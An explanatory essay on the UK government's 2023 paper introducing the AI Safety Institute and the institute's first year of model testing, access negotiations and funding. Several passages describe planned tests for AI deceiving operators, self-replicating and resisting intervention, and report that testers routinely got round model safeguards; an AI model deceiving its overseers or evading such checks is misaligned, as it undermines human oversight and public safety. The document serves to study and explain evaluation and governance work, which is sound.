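# "Introducing the AI Safety Institute": the UK government's overview paper of November 2023, updated January 2024

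## Where the paper came from and why it carries two dates

The AI Safety Institute is a British government body that tests the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and for safeguards that fail. It opened on 2 November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On the day it opened, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published a policy paper about it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper opens with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, and its thirteen pages of text cover the institute's mission, planned work, hoped-for partners and funding. GOV.UK, the government's website, lists it as "AI Safety Institute: overview" and shows a second date, 17 January 2024, beside the first. The listing is for the same paper, though people often take it for a separate one published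 that January.

Its number, CP 960, marks it as a command paper. *Types of parliamentary paper*, The National Archives' guide for government departments, describes command papers as documents on major government initiatives that a minister lays before Parliament, nominally on the orders of the monarch. The series includes white papers, treaties, draft bills and replies to select committees. A department uses a command paper to tell MPs and peers what it intends to do, but the paper makes no law. CP 960 therefore gave the institute no power to demand a model from a company, inspect a company's own test results or hold back a release. DSIT wrote in the paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

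Ministers used two terms for the systems that concerned them, "frontier AI" and "advanced AI". For the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Norton Rose Fulbright's briefing *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) reproduced that wording. Under this definition, a model at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualified once better ones appeared. DSIT's definition, at the back of the paper, is looser. The department acknowledged that both terms are contested, took them to mean the cutting edge of AI, and included narrow systems, which do one specific task, where these could do great harm. DSIT said this matched the scope of the summit,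 and *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, by a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, confirms that the organisers had also put dangerous narrow AI on the agenda.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose aims went beyond safety. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Donelan announced £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Foundation models are AI systems that developers train on huge volumes of text, images or other data and that can then do many kinds of task. They include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for such models and on procurement for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Ministers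 wanted "sovereign" national capabilities, and they cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Donelan also called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the UK could develop, because the public and business would need to trust the technology before they adopted it.

In CP 960, DSIT dated the Taskforce to April 2023, though strictly only the money was new that month. According to the April press release, the government had announced the Taskforce a month earlier in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its security and foreign policy.

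Over the summer the team's focus shifted towards safety. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*), and on 7 September the team changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained the shift in its first progress report, warning that AI systems better at writing software could make cyberattacks worse and that systems better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He argued that a neutral third party should measure these risks. When he arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, by his count, the team had more than fifty years of such experience combined. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Anne Keast-Butler,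 the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

Hogarth often described the Taskforce as a start-up inside government. Administratively, it was part of DSIT, whose most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. The Taskforce also kept its older aims. On 19 September ministers told Parliament, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that its staff would develop safety research, strengthen the UK's AI capability and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector.

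The institute was first mentioned publicly on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing their models, that they were competing to build the best ones quickest, and that even they did not always understand what a model might become capable of. He argued that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He also argued against early legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The UK chose "not to rush to regulate" and to build up the state's own ability to examine models. This is why the overview paper describes testing companies' products but places no legal duties on the companies.

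DSIT launched the institute a week later, on the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The paper was ready before the summit ended. Its print file carries a production stamp of 13:00 on 1 November, the first day, so officials had already written in the past tense about what the countries "agreed" there. The press release for the launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included messages of support from the US, Singaporean, Canadian and Japanese governments and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It gave the institute's mission as to "prevent surprise" to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI, and Markson (2023) repeated that wording in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, for Civil Service World. CP 960 uses the weaker verb "minimise", which fits the rest of the paper better because DSIT admitted there that tests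 might not find the limits of what a system can do.

Donelan sent the paper the same day to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In the covering letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described the Taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure" and wrote that the government would publish the attached document that day, which confirms the November date independently of GOV.UK. Most of the letter repeats the paper's section on mission and scope almost word for word, but a few differences suggest an earlier draft. Donelan wrote that only governments could run tests that touch on national security partly because these "could have legal ramifications for private actors". The paper mentions only the need for very sensitive knowledge. She also wrote that the institute would work with government and the private sector, to which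 DSIT's paper adds academia and civil society.

Only part of the Taskforce became the institute. The institute took over its safety research and evaluations, along with the research team, the advisory board and Hogarth as chair. Finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy functions, although these aims had taken up most of the ministers' announcement in April.

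This division makes one of the paper's funding claims hard to judge. DSIT wrote that, with the initial £100 million for the Taskforce, the UK was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country, as Sunak had also claimed in his speech. But the government had first announced that £100 million for model infrastructure and public-service procurement. DSIT did not say in the paper or the April press release how much of it went to safety, so the comparison may include a good deal of spending that had little to do with safety. The paper also uses the Taskforce's budget as the baseline for its pledge of further funding for the rest of the decade.

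### One text, two dates

The landing page on GOV.UK, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2023), is marked "Published 2 November 2023" and "Last updated 17 January 2024". Its change log has two entries, "First published" and, for the update, "AI Safety Institute page added". The paper is available there as a web page and two PDFs, one for screens and one for printing. The web version, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), has the January date at the top and, a few lines below, November 2023, the number CP 960 and the same ISBN as the printed booklet.

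Side by side, the web text and the November PDF have the same foreword, mission, functions, boxes on evaluation and research, partnerships, funding and definitions, in the same order. The differences are small:

| November 2023 PDF | Web version |
|---|---|
| three core functions | 3 core functions |
| four areas of interest | 4 areas of interest |
| £100m, £20bn | £100 million, £20 billion |
| 2024/25 funding | 2024 to 2025 funding |
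| the UK Government | the UK government |
| develop chemical weapons | help develop chemical weapons |

Most of these changes look like GOV.UK house style, which applies to everything on the site and, according to *How to use the style guide*, covers numbers and capital letters. The change to the line on chemical weapons also slightly alters its meaning. In the PDF, DSIT listed using AI to "develop" such weapons as a possible misuse. The web version has "help develop", which is a more careful claim because it leaves the main work to humans. The line is part of a general list of risks in the introduction, and none of the institute's tasks depends on it.

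A new policy under the old number would also have broken the rules for command papers. Under The National Archives' *Should a document be a Command Paper?*, a department must publish the same document it laid before Parliament, including the number and the ISBN. Read strictly, that rule also forbids adding the word "help", though the print PDF keeps the original wording.

The time references in the web version also date from November, and anyone revising the paper in January would have had to change at least some of them. The Taskforce becomes the institute "as of today", and the search for a chief executive "will launch shortly". The Prime Minister announced the companies' promise of access to their models "earlier this year", which in a text of 17 January 2024 would mean the previous two weeks or so, but he had already announced it by the time of the Taskforce's September report.

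DSIT did not explain the January entry beyond its five words. The entry most naturally means that staff added the web version that day to a listing that had offered only PDFs, but there is some evidence against this inference. The Convergence Analysis post, which by its contents dates from November 2023, quotes the funding pledge with "2024 to 2025", as in the web version, rather than the PDF's "2024/25". The post's writer may have changed the date format. If not, the web text was already online in November and the note refers to something else, possibly the AI Safety Institute's separate GOV.UK page, which contains little more than the mission statement. Neither explanation involves a new paper.

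By mid-January 2024 the institute was eleven weeks old, and a paper written that month would have had things to report, but CP 960 gives no staff numbers, chief executive's name or test results. On 5 February, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers and announced two research directors in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published a document on its approach to evaluations on 9 February. It released its first technical post on test results, from an exercise in April, with its *Fourth progress report*, shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024.

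## What the paper says: mission, three functions and structure

DSIT gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unforeseen advances in AI. In the foreword, Donelan compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that caught the West unprepared in 1957. To avoid similar surprises, the institute would build "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing the risks of advanced AI. "Sociotechnical" means treating the technical and social sides of a problem together. For example, a model can pick up a bias from its training data and magnify it in its advice to the public.

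This mission concerns what the government knows, so the institute could fulfil it even if a dangerous model reached the public, provided the government had known about the danger beforehand. DSIT assigned the institute three functions that fit this mission: evaluating AI systems, carrying out safety research, and helping companies, governments and the public exchange information.

### Why a state body

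DSIT argued that the state should test AI models, even though companies already tested their own, because the companies' tests followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Companies ran most tests of the most advanced systems internally, and nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. Tests related to national security also need secret knowledge that only governments have.

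In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave the example of GPT-4. OpenAI finished the model in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly in-house. Clifford thought this responsible, but pointed out that OpenAI had no significant rival at the time and that each month spent testing its next model would delay the release while competitors advanced. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, added that the science of evaluation was young and that this strengthened the case for public funding.

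In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) repeated his October claim that only the developers were testing new models. This was an overstatement, since the Frontier AI Taskforce had already reported that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their systems before release. DSIT's overview paper more carefully acknowledged that a few private organisations did such work. The paper's national-security argument still holds, because such outside testers would not have the government's secret knowledge.

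DSIT wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would "not determine government regulation". Under the AI Regulation White Paper of March 2023, existing regulators were to handle AI in their own sectors. The institute would send them evidence, partly through the Central AI Risk Function, a new team in DSIT. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, Donelan defended the lack of new law on the grounds that legislation took about a year and the next models would arrive within six months. The government planned no AI bill for that parliamentary session.

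### Evaluations and their limits

DSIT defined evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. Box 1 of the paper lists four areas that early evaluations would probably cover.

Dual-use capabilities can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The institute would measure how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign. The main concern is whether the model makes the harm meaningfully easier, because a chatbot that repeats a textbook may add little. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one way to test this, by comparing people who have AI assistance with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

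DSIT's category of societal impacts included biased outputs, manipulation, psychological harm, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. Some of this testing would have to wait for usage data and incident reports after release. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute's staff had demonstrated at the summit how a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class.

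For system safety and security, the institute would test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. DSIT conceded that existing safeguards could not stop determined people. Testers would attack complete systems, by hand or with automated tools, and would also examine individual safeguards. The department was also concerned about the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

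Loss of control was the most speculative area. DSIT thought people might become unable to constrain very capable, autonomous systems. The institute would look for abilities that could make this possible, such as deceiving human operators, self-replicating and adapting to attempts to intervene. It might also track how far AI could help build more powerful AI, which could speed up progress sharply.

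DSIT accepted that these tests might miss some of a model's abilities and might not prove that safeguards work. The institute would therefore not declare any system "safe" and would leave release decisions to others. Success at a dangerous task is good evidence that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. The tests can give early warning, which DSIT described as their purpose, but are much weaker as a guarantee of safety. After its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute likewise judged the science too immature for certification.

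### Research and the risk of underestimating models

The second function was research, which DSIT set out in three strands in Box 2. The projects were all examples of what the institute "may pursue", and it would take on only work that universities and companies could not or did not do.

The first strand was to build practical tools for governing AI. These included ways to search training data for bias, processes that give more people a say in how developers build models, and secure methods for prompting or fine-tuning a model with sensitive data. (Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small specialised dataset.) DSIT also suggested methods for checking whether a system complies with UK or foreign rules. The institute would have no rules of its own to enforce, but it might supply regulators with these tools.

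Another strand was the science of evaluation. DSIT was concerned about an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to get better results from it. They can write better instructions, provide tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and choose the best. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

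The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from 2026, shows how large the gap can be. Researchers gave AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. The researchers also estimated the longest tasks that the best models could complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When they raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Extra computation did not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a test of healthcare tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. But where extra computation does help, a test with a small token budget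 can leave a government exposed to the kind of surprise that the institute was meant to minimise.

The remaining strand covered neglected approaches to making AI safer. DSIT's examples included the effects of training models on synthetic data, ways to weaken the filter bubbles that personalised assistants may create, and methods for responsible open-source development.

### Information exchange

DSIT found large gaps between what AI companies knew and what governments, academics and the public knew. It attributed these gaps to technical complexity, competition, legal obstacles and safety concerns. The institute would set up channels for sharing information, but only "on a voluntary basis" and within existing privacy and data law.

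Companies also had trouble sharing information with each other, because of competition law and worries about intellectual property. DSIT proposed that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a companion paper from the week before, suggests that companies could give sensitive information to the government, which would pass it on to industry in aggregated or anonymised form. A company that found a new way around its own safeguards could then help warn its rivals without revealing its identity.

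Two further proposals concerned reporting harm. The institute could support a clear process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use. It could also help create a process for companies to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety, where regulators did not already have one. The companion paper recommends that companies tell governments about security and safety incidents, including near misses, with details of the model involved, the harm and how they could have avoided it. DSIT compared several of its proposals with established practice in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. The comparison is generous, because nuclear operators and food businesses have legal duties to report certain incidents, and the overview paper created no such duty for AI companies.

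The institute would share its own findings "appropriately". Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT wanted to work as openly as possible but could not when testing the most sensitive capabilities. The public would therefore see least of the national-security testing, which DSIT said only a government could do.

### People, computers and money

The institute inherited an advisory board. Besides Bengio and Keast-Butler, its first members included Clifford as vice-chair, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, two national-security officials and a senior doctor. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and DSIT had yet to appoint a chief executive. In December Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Hogarth was unpaid and had agreed to give up all his holdings in companies within the team's scope. At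 the same hearing Donelan called the institute "part of the Department". DSIT described it as permanent, but it had no statute of its own, so ministers could reorganise it without passing a law.

The institute would have priority access to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded network of supercomputers. According to the government's launch press release, the network would cost £300 million and include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Neither machine was in service when the paper came out. In December, Donelan expected Dawn within weeks and Isambard-AI the following summer.

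DSIT pledged to continue the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, but the paper does not give the figure. Mian told MPs that £100 million covered two financial years, 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025, and that the same level would continue until 2030. An even split would make it £50 million a year, but he did not say that the split was even. Mian said the government wanted to create certainty about funding, but the pledge depended on the institute showing that it still needed that much public money.

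### Partners

DSIT planned to work with other governments, AI companies, testing firms, universities, civil society and the security services. The UK had already agreed partnerships with the new US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore. DSIT also wanted AI companies to lend staff to the institute. This would bring in scarce expertise, but it is in tension with the aim of testing "independent of commercial pressures".

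The Institute's most definite international task was to house the secretariat for the "State of the Science" report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The countries at the summit had agreed to support the report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them. Clifford compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It became the International AI Safety Report, published in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

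### Safety and security

DSIT included both AI safety and AI security in the institute's scope and defined them separately. AI safety means understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect anything from one person to the whole world, and may be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them.

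Safety, in this sense, means protecting people from harm caused by AI, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a chemical weapon. Security means protecting the AI system itself, for example from a spy who wants to steal the chatbot's weights. Such a theft becomes a safety problem too once someone uses the stolen model to cause harm. DSIT's definition of safety also covers biased advice, even when nobody intended the bias. When the institute changed its name in 2025, Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State, used "security" more broadly, to include weapons, cyberattacks and fraud carried out with AI.

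### One model's path through the design

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to give access for testing, but that the agreement was not binding and they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The agreement was even looser than he suggested, because the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of what the session agreed, records only that companies and governments recognise the importance of collaborating on tests and does not mention access to models. Three leading companies had separately promised the Taskforce access to their models, and officials were still negotiating the detailed terms. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found that the government's institute still relied on voluntary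 cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

How much access testers get also depends on the company's goodwill. Clifford said that the government was not asking for model weights, because it needed to test models in the form the public would use. It did have "logging-free access", which meant that companies would not use the testers' inputs in future models. The UK government's companion paper describes much fuller access, including the ability to fine-tune a model and to test a version without its safeguards, but does not require companies to provide it. Fuller access would help testers assess the risk from stolen weights, one of the concerns in Box 1. A thief could remove the safeguards, and testers who had only the public chatbot might not learn what the model could do without them. *Expanding External Access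 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators still often received limited access and information, and little time.

Once it has access, the institute chooses and runs its own tests. This step depends least on the company's goodwill, although the company sets the release date and so largely controls how long the testers have.

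If the tests show that the chatbot gives real help with planning a cyberattack, the institute can tell the company and, within the limits of secrecy and any confidentiality terms, other parts of government. At the summit, governments said they would "plan to" share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely, but this depends on goodwill between governments.

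The company then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. DSIT hoped that companies would respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified risks, but it gave the institute no power to compel them, so this decision too depends on the company's goodwill. An existing regulator could compel the company to act if the chatbot broke a law within its remit. Ministers could also propose a new law, but it would come too late for a summer release.

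After the release, the institute can test the chatbot as any customer can, without a special agreement, but by then the public can use it too. The company can still add safeguards or withdraw the chatbot, though it cannot take back any weights it has published.

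## The first year: how the plan was carried out, January 2024 to January 2025

The institute (AISI) entered 2024 with a long list of tasks and a small staff. In his *Third progress report* of 5 February, Hogarth (2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, up from 23. One of his two new research directors, Geoffrey Irving, had led a Google DeepMind team working on scalable alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions as they grow more capable. The other, Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of work on societal impacts. David Krueger, who had helped to set up the Taskforce, returned to academia. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director only in October, was leaving that role but would work with the institute in some other way.

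By May the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, planned to open an office in San Francisco, and had appointed Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. By November Oliver Ilott was running the institute, as director rather than chief executive. On its first anniversary, he and Leung reviewed its work in *Our First Year*. The review gives no headcount, so it doesn't show whether the institute was on course for its staffing target.

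### A tighter agenda for testing

The overview paper listed four areas for early tests. On 9 February the AI Safety Institute kept all four but redefined them to focus on risks that it considered significant and plausible, and that its staff or partners could already test.

For misuse, the institute chose to work on chemistry and biology and on cyberattacks. It left out large disinformation campaigns, which DSIT had put in the same category. Work on safeguards now meant testing how well they withstood attempts to get round them, with no mention of stolen model weights. Two broader questions replaced DSIT's long list of societal harms: how contact with AI systems affects people, and what tasks they use the systems for. The plans for loss of control became more definite. DSIT had written that the institute might track AI's ability to help build more powerful AI. The institute would now test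 for this ability, along with self-copying and deception.

The institute also said it could not test every new release, so it would choose the models it judged most likely to have harmful abilities, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model was. It planned to begin with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, and use the results to decide which areas experts should examine more closely.

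The institute kept the details of its methods confidential, because anyone who knew them might manipulate the results, and said it would publish only some of its findings. This is a reasonable precaution, but it meant that outsiders could not fully verify its tests. DSIT had made the same complaint about the companies' own tests.

The same document gave results from the demonstrations at Bletchley Park. The accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In the career advice test that Clifford had described to MPs, a model advised a teenager interested in French and history. When the model was told that the teenager's parents were affluent, it recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian.

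The evidence on cyberattacks was weaker. Experts at the security firm Trail of Bits judged that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, but they had no comparison group working without a model, so they could not measure how much difference the model made.

### The first published results

The institute published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Staff tested five language models that the public could already use. They called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name the developers.

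In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 unpublished questions. Most did about as well as human experts, who answered some of the same questions and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. The questions tested only knowledge, and answering a question about laboratory work does not show an ability to do the work. The institute planned to test models on longer scientific tasks next and was already running controlled trials to measure how much a model improves people's performance.

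The cybersecurity tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to solve a security problem to get a piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges for high-school students but made little progress on the 12 for university students. They did about as well on ten new challenges that the institute had kept private, so they probably had not just memorised solutions from their training data.

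Staff also gave some of the models software tasks to complete without help. Two models finished between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and no model finished any of the long tasks, which could take an expert more than four hours. The models often began with a sensible plan but then failed to test their work properly or correct early mistakes. The institute's 2026 estimates, though based on other tasks, show that these scores are out of date.

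The clearest results were on safeguards. Staff tried fairly basic attacks on four of the models, and all four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not make the models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects noticeably less accurate, which suggests that the harmful answers could be accurate too. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model. The public learned that safeguards in general were weak, but not which developers' models had given the harmful answers.

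### Tests before release

In the spring the AI Safety Institute said only that it had tested one frontier model before release. At the end of the year it published results for named models from two joint exercises with the US AI Safety Institute, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms that both institutes tested a version of o1 before its release.

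In most of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Before the tests, staff ran trial tasks and fixed any faults in their set-up that might have limited the model's performance, according to the full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

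The table gives the main scores from two joint reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The testers compared each new model with similar ones already on the market.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
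| UK: "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The overview's figure of 36% for o1 on the apprentice tasks is doubtful, because the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46%, level with the best comparison model. The smaller gaps in the table may also be within the margin of error.

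Overall, neither model scored far ahead of those already on sale, although o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. The testers may have underestimated both models, because they had limited time with each and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The early version of o1 they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around these faults, but US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and the o1 tests did not cover safeguards. For Claude, both institutes could routinely get round the safeguards they tested.

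In both exercises the UK institute withheld its findings on biology, in keeping with Mian's warning to MPs about the most sensitive tests. The published biology results came from the American testers, who found that Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of research questions, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given specialist software.

### Research and shared tools

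In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, under an open-source licence. It was the research function's most widely used product. Testers use it to set a model questions or tasks, give it tools and score the results. Say writes in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* that it can assess what a model knows, how well it reasons and what it can do autonomously. In November Ilott and Leung, who were releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations to go with Inspect, reported that other governments and some leading developers were using it. The American testers used Inspect to build their agents for o1's cybersecurity challenges.

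Inspect partly addresses DSIT's complaint that companies' tests had no common standard. Two laboratories can now run the same test in the same way and compare the scores. The software does not specify which tests a company should run or what score should cause concern.

The rest of the research programme moved away from the overview paper's examples, such as ways to weaken filter bubbles. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute listed its topics as elicitation, attacks on safeguards, methods for explaining and changing how models behave, and new approaches to alignment. Later that year it invited outside researchers to collaborate on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

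The institute also began to fund research on what it called systemic safety. It argued in May that many risks come from how people use a model and not from the model alone, so a government needs to know whether society could withstand the effects as well as what the model can do. Donelan was to announce a programme on this at the Seoul summit that month, and the funding had begun by November.

### Information exchange between governments

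In April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists the memorandum's terms: joint tests of advanced models, shared research, shared access to models and exchanges of staff. The tests of Claude and o1 were the agreement's most visible result. A partnership with Canada followed in May.

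By November, ten countries or blocs had AI safety institutes or an equivalent, and the ten had formed an international network that was about to hold its first meeting. Ilott and Leung wanted its members to agree in advance which harms concerned them and how to detect those harms, so that they could react quickly to a dangerous model. At Seoul, 28 international partners had agreed that frontier models should have suitable safeguards if they had certain capabilities, including some related to chemical and biological weapons and to evading human oversight. The partners had not yet defined the exact thresholds.

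The institute also provided the secretariat for Bengio's report, as DSIT had promised. The report's advisory panel, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, first met in January 2024. The interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May, the week before the Seoul summit. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI, the technical methods for assessing and reducing them, and the points on which scientists disagree. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time for the next summit, in Paris.

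There is less evidence of progress with companies and the public. Neither Hogarth's February report nor Ilott and Leung's review mentions the Institute acting as a go-between for rival companies or developing a way for the public to report harms.

### The argument over voluntary access

The main objection to the institute's design is that the institute depends on the companies it is supposed to check. Its early negotiations over access support this objection. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak obtained the first promises of access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, before anyone had worked out what "access" meant. British officials then asked for the model weights. The companies refused to consider it because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand the same. The officials dropped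 the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

The companies agreed not to log the tests, because some researchers feared that a company that could watch them might adjust its model to pass. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give detailed advice on a harmless virus can also do so on a dangerous one. State testers can still use secret knowledge to choose their questions and judge the answers, but this arrangement makes their advantage over private testers smaller than DSIT had implied.

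In early 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long tests would take and what would happen if a test revealed a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a brief summary of a Financial Times report.

By the spring, there were reports that some developers were not giving the institute their models before release. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed these reports in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. It praised the institute's staff but called the reported problems, "if accurate, a major concern". It argued that testing models already on the market was worthwhile, but that releasing models without the promised independent assessment would undermine the institute's mission and public trust.

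The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported the refusals as fact and as a breach of the Bletchley Park agreement, whereas the committee had included the caveat "if accurate". Whether the refusals were a breach also depends on what the companies had agreed to. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* quotes the committee's chair, Greg Clark, as saying that developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute, but the official statement from the summit contains no such promise.

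Parliament had few ways to find out for itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer from the same month, Camrose (2024) said that the institute reported to the Secretary of State and would publish findings where commercial confidentiality and national security allowed. The government's formal reply to the MPs came out in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months later and after a change of government.

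The institute answered in May that it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release, and the results at the end of the year partly support this. It tested 16 models in its first year. TIME counted at least three tested before launch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The Gemini test had not been made public, and two people who knew about it said it found no significant new risks. Three of the most important developers had therefore let the institute test a model before launch at least once. But nine companies had signed up at Bletchley Park, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had refused or the institute had never asked them.

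The late-2024 tests also show that access to a model before release guarantees little. The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before release, but the public could read them only four weeks after release for Claude and 13 days after for o1. The institute does not usually disclose whether a company changed anything in response, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests made either model safer.

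Irving acknowledged the problem of dependence. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He did not rule out asking for weights again if the institute built a team that could study them. Leung argued that a body representing the public should make decisions about such a powerful technology, and that a government needs its own experts before it can make them. This is a good argument for having an institute, but it does not explain why the institute should lack the power to demand a model, since ministers could give it that power without losing the expertise.

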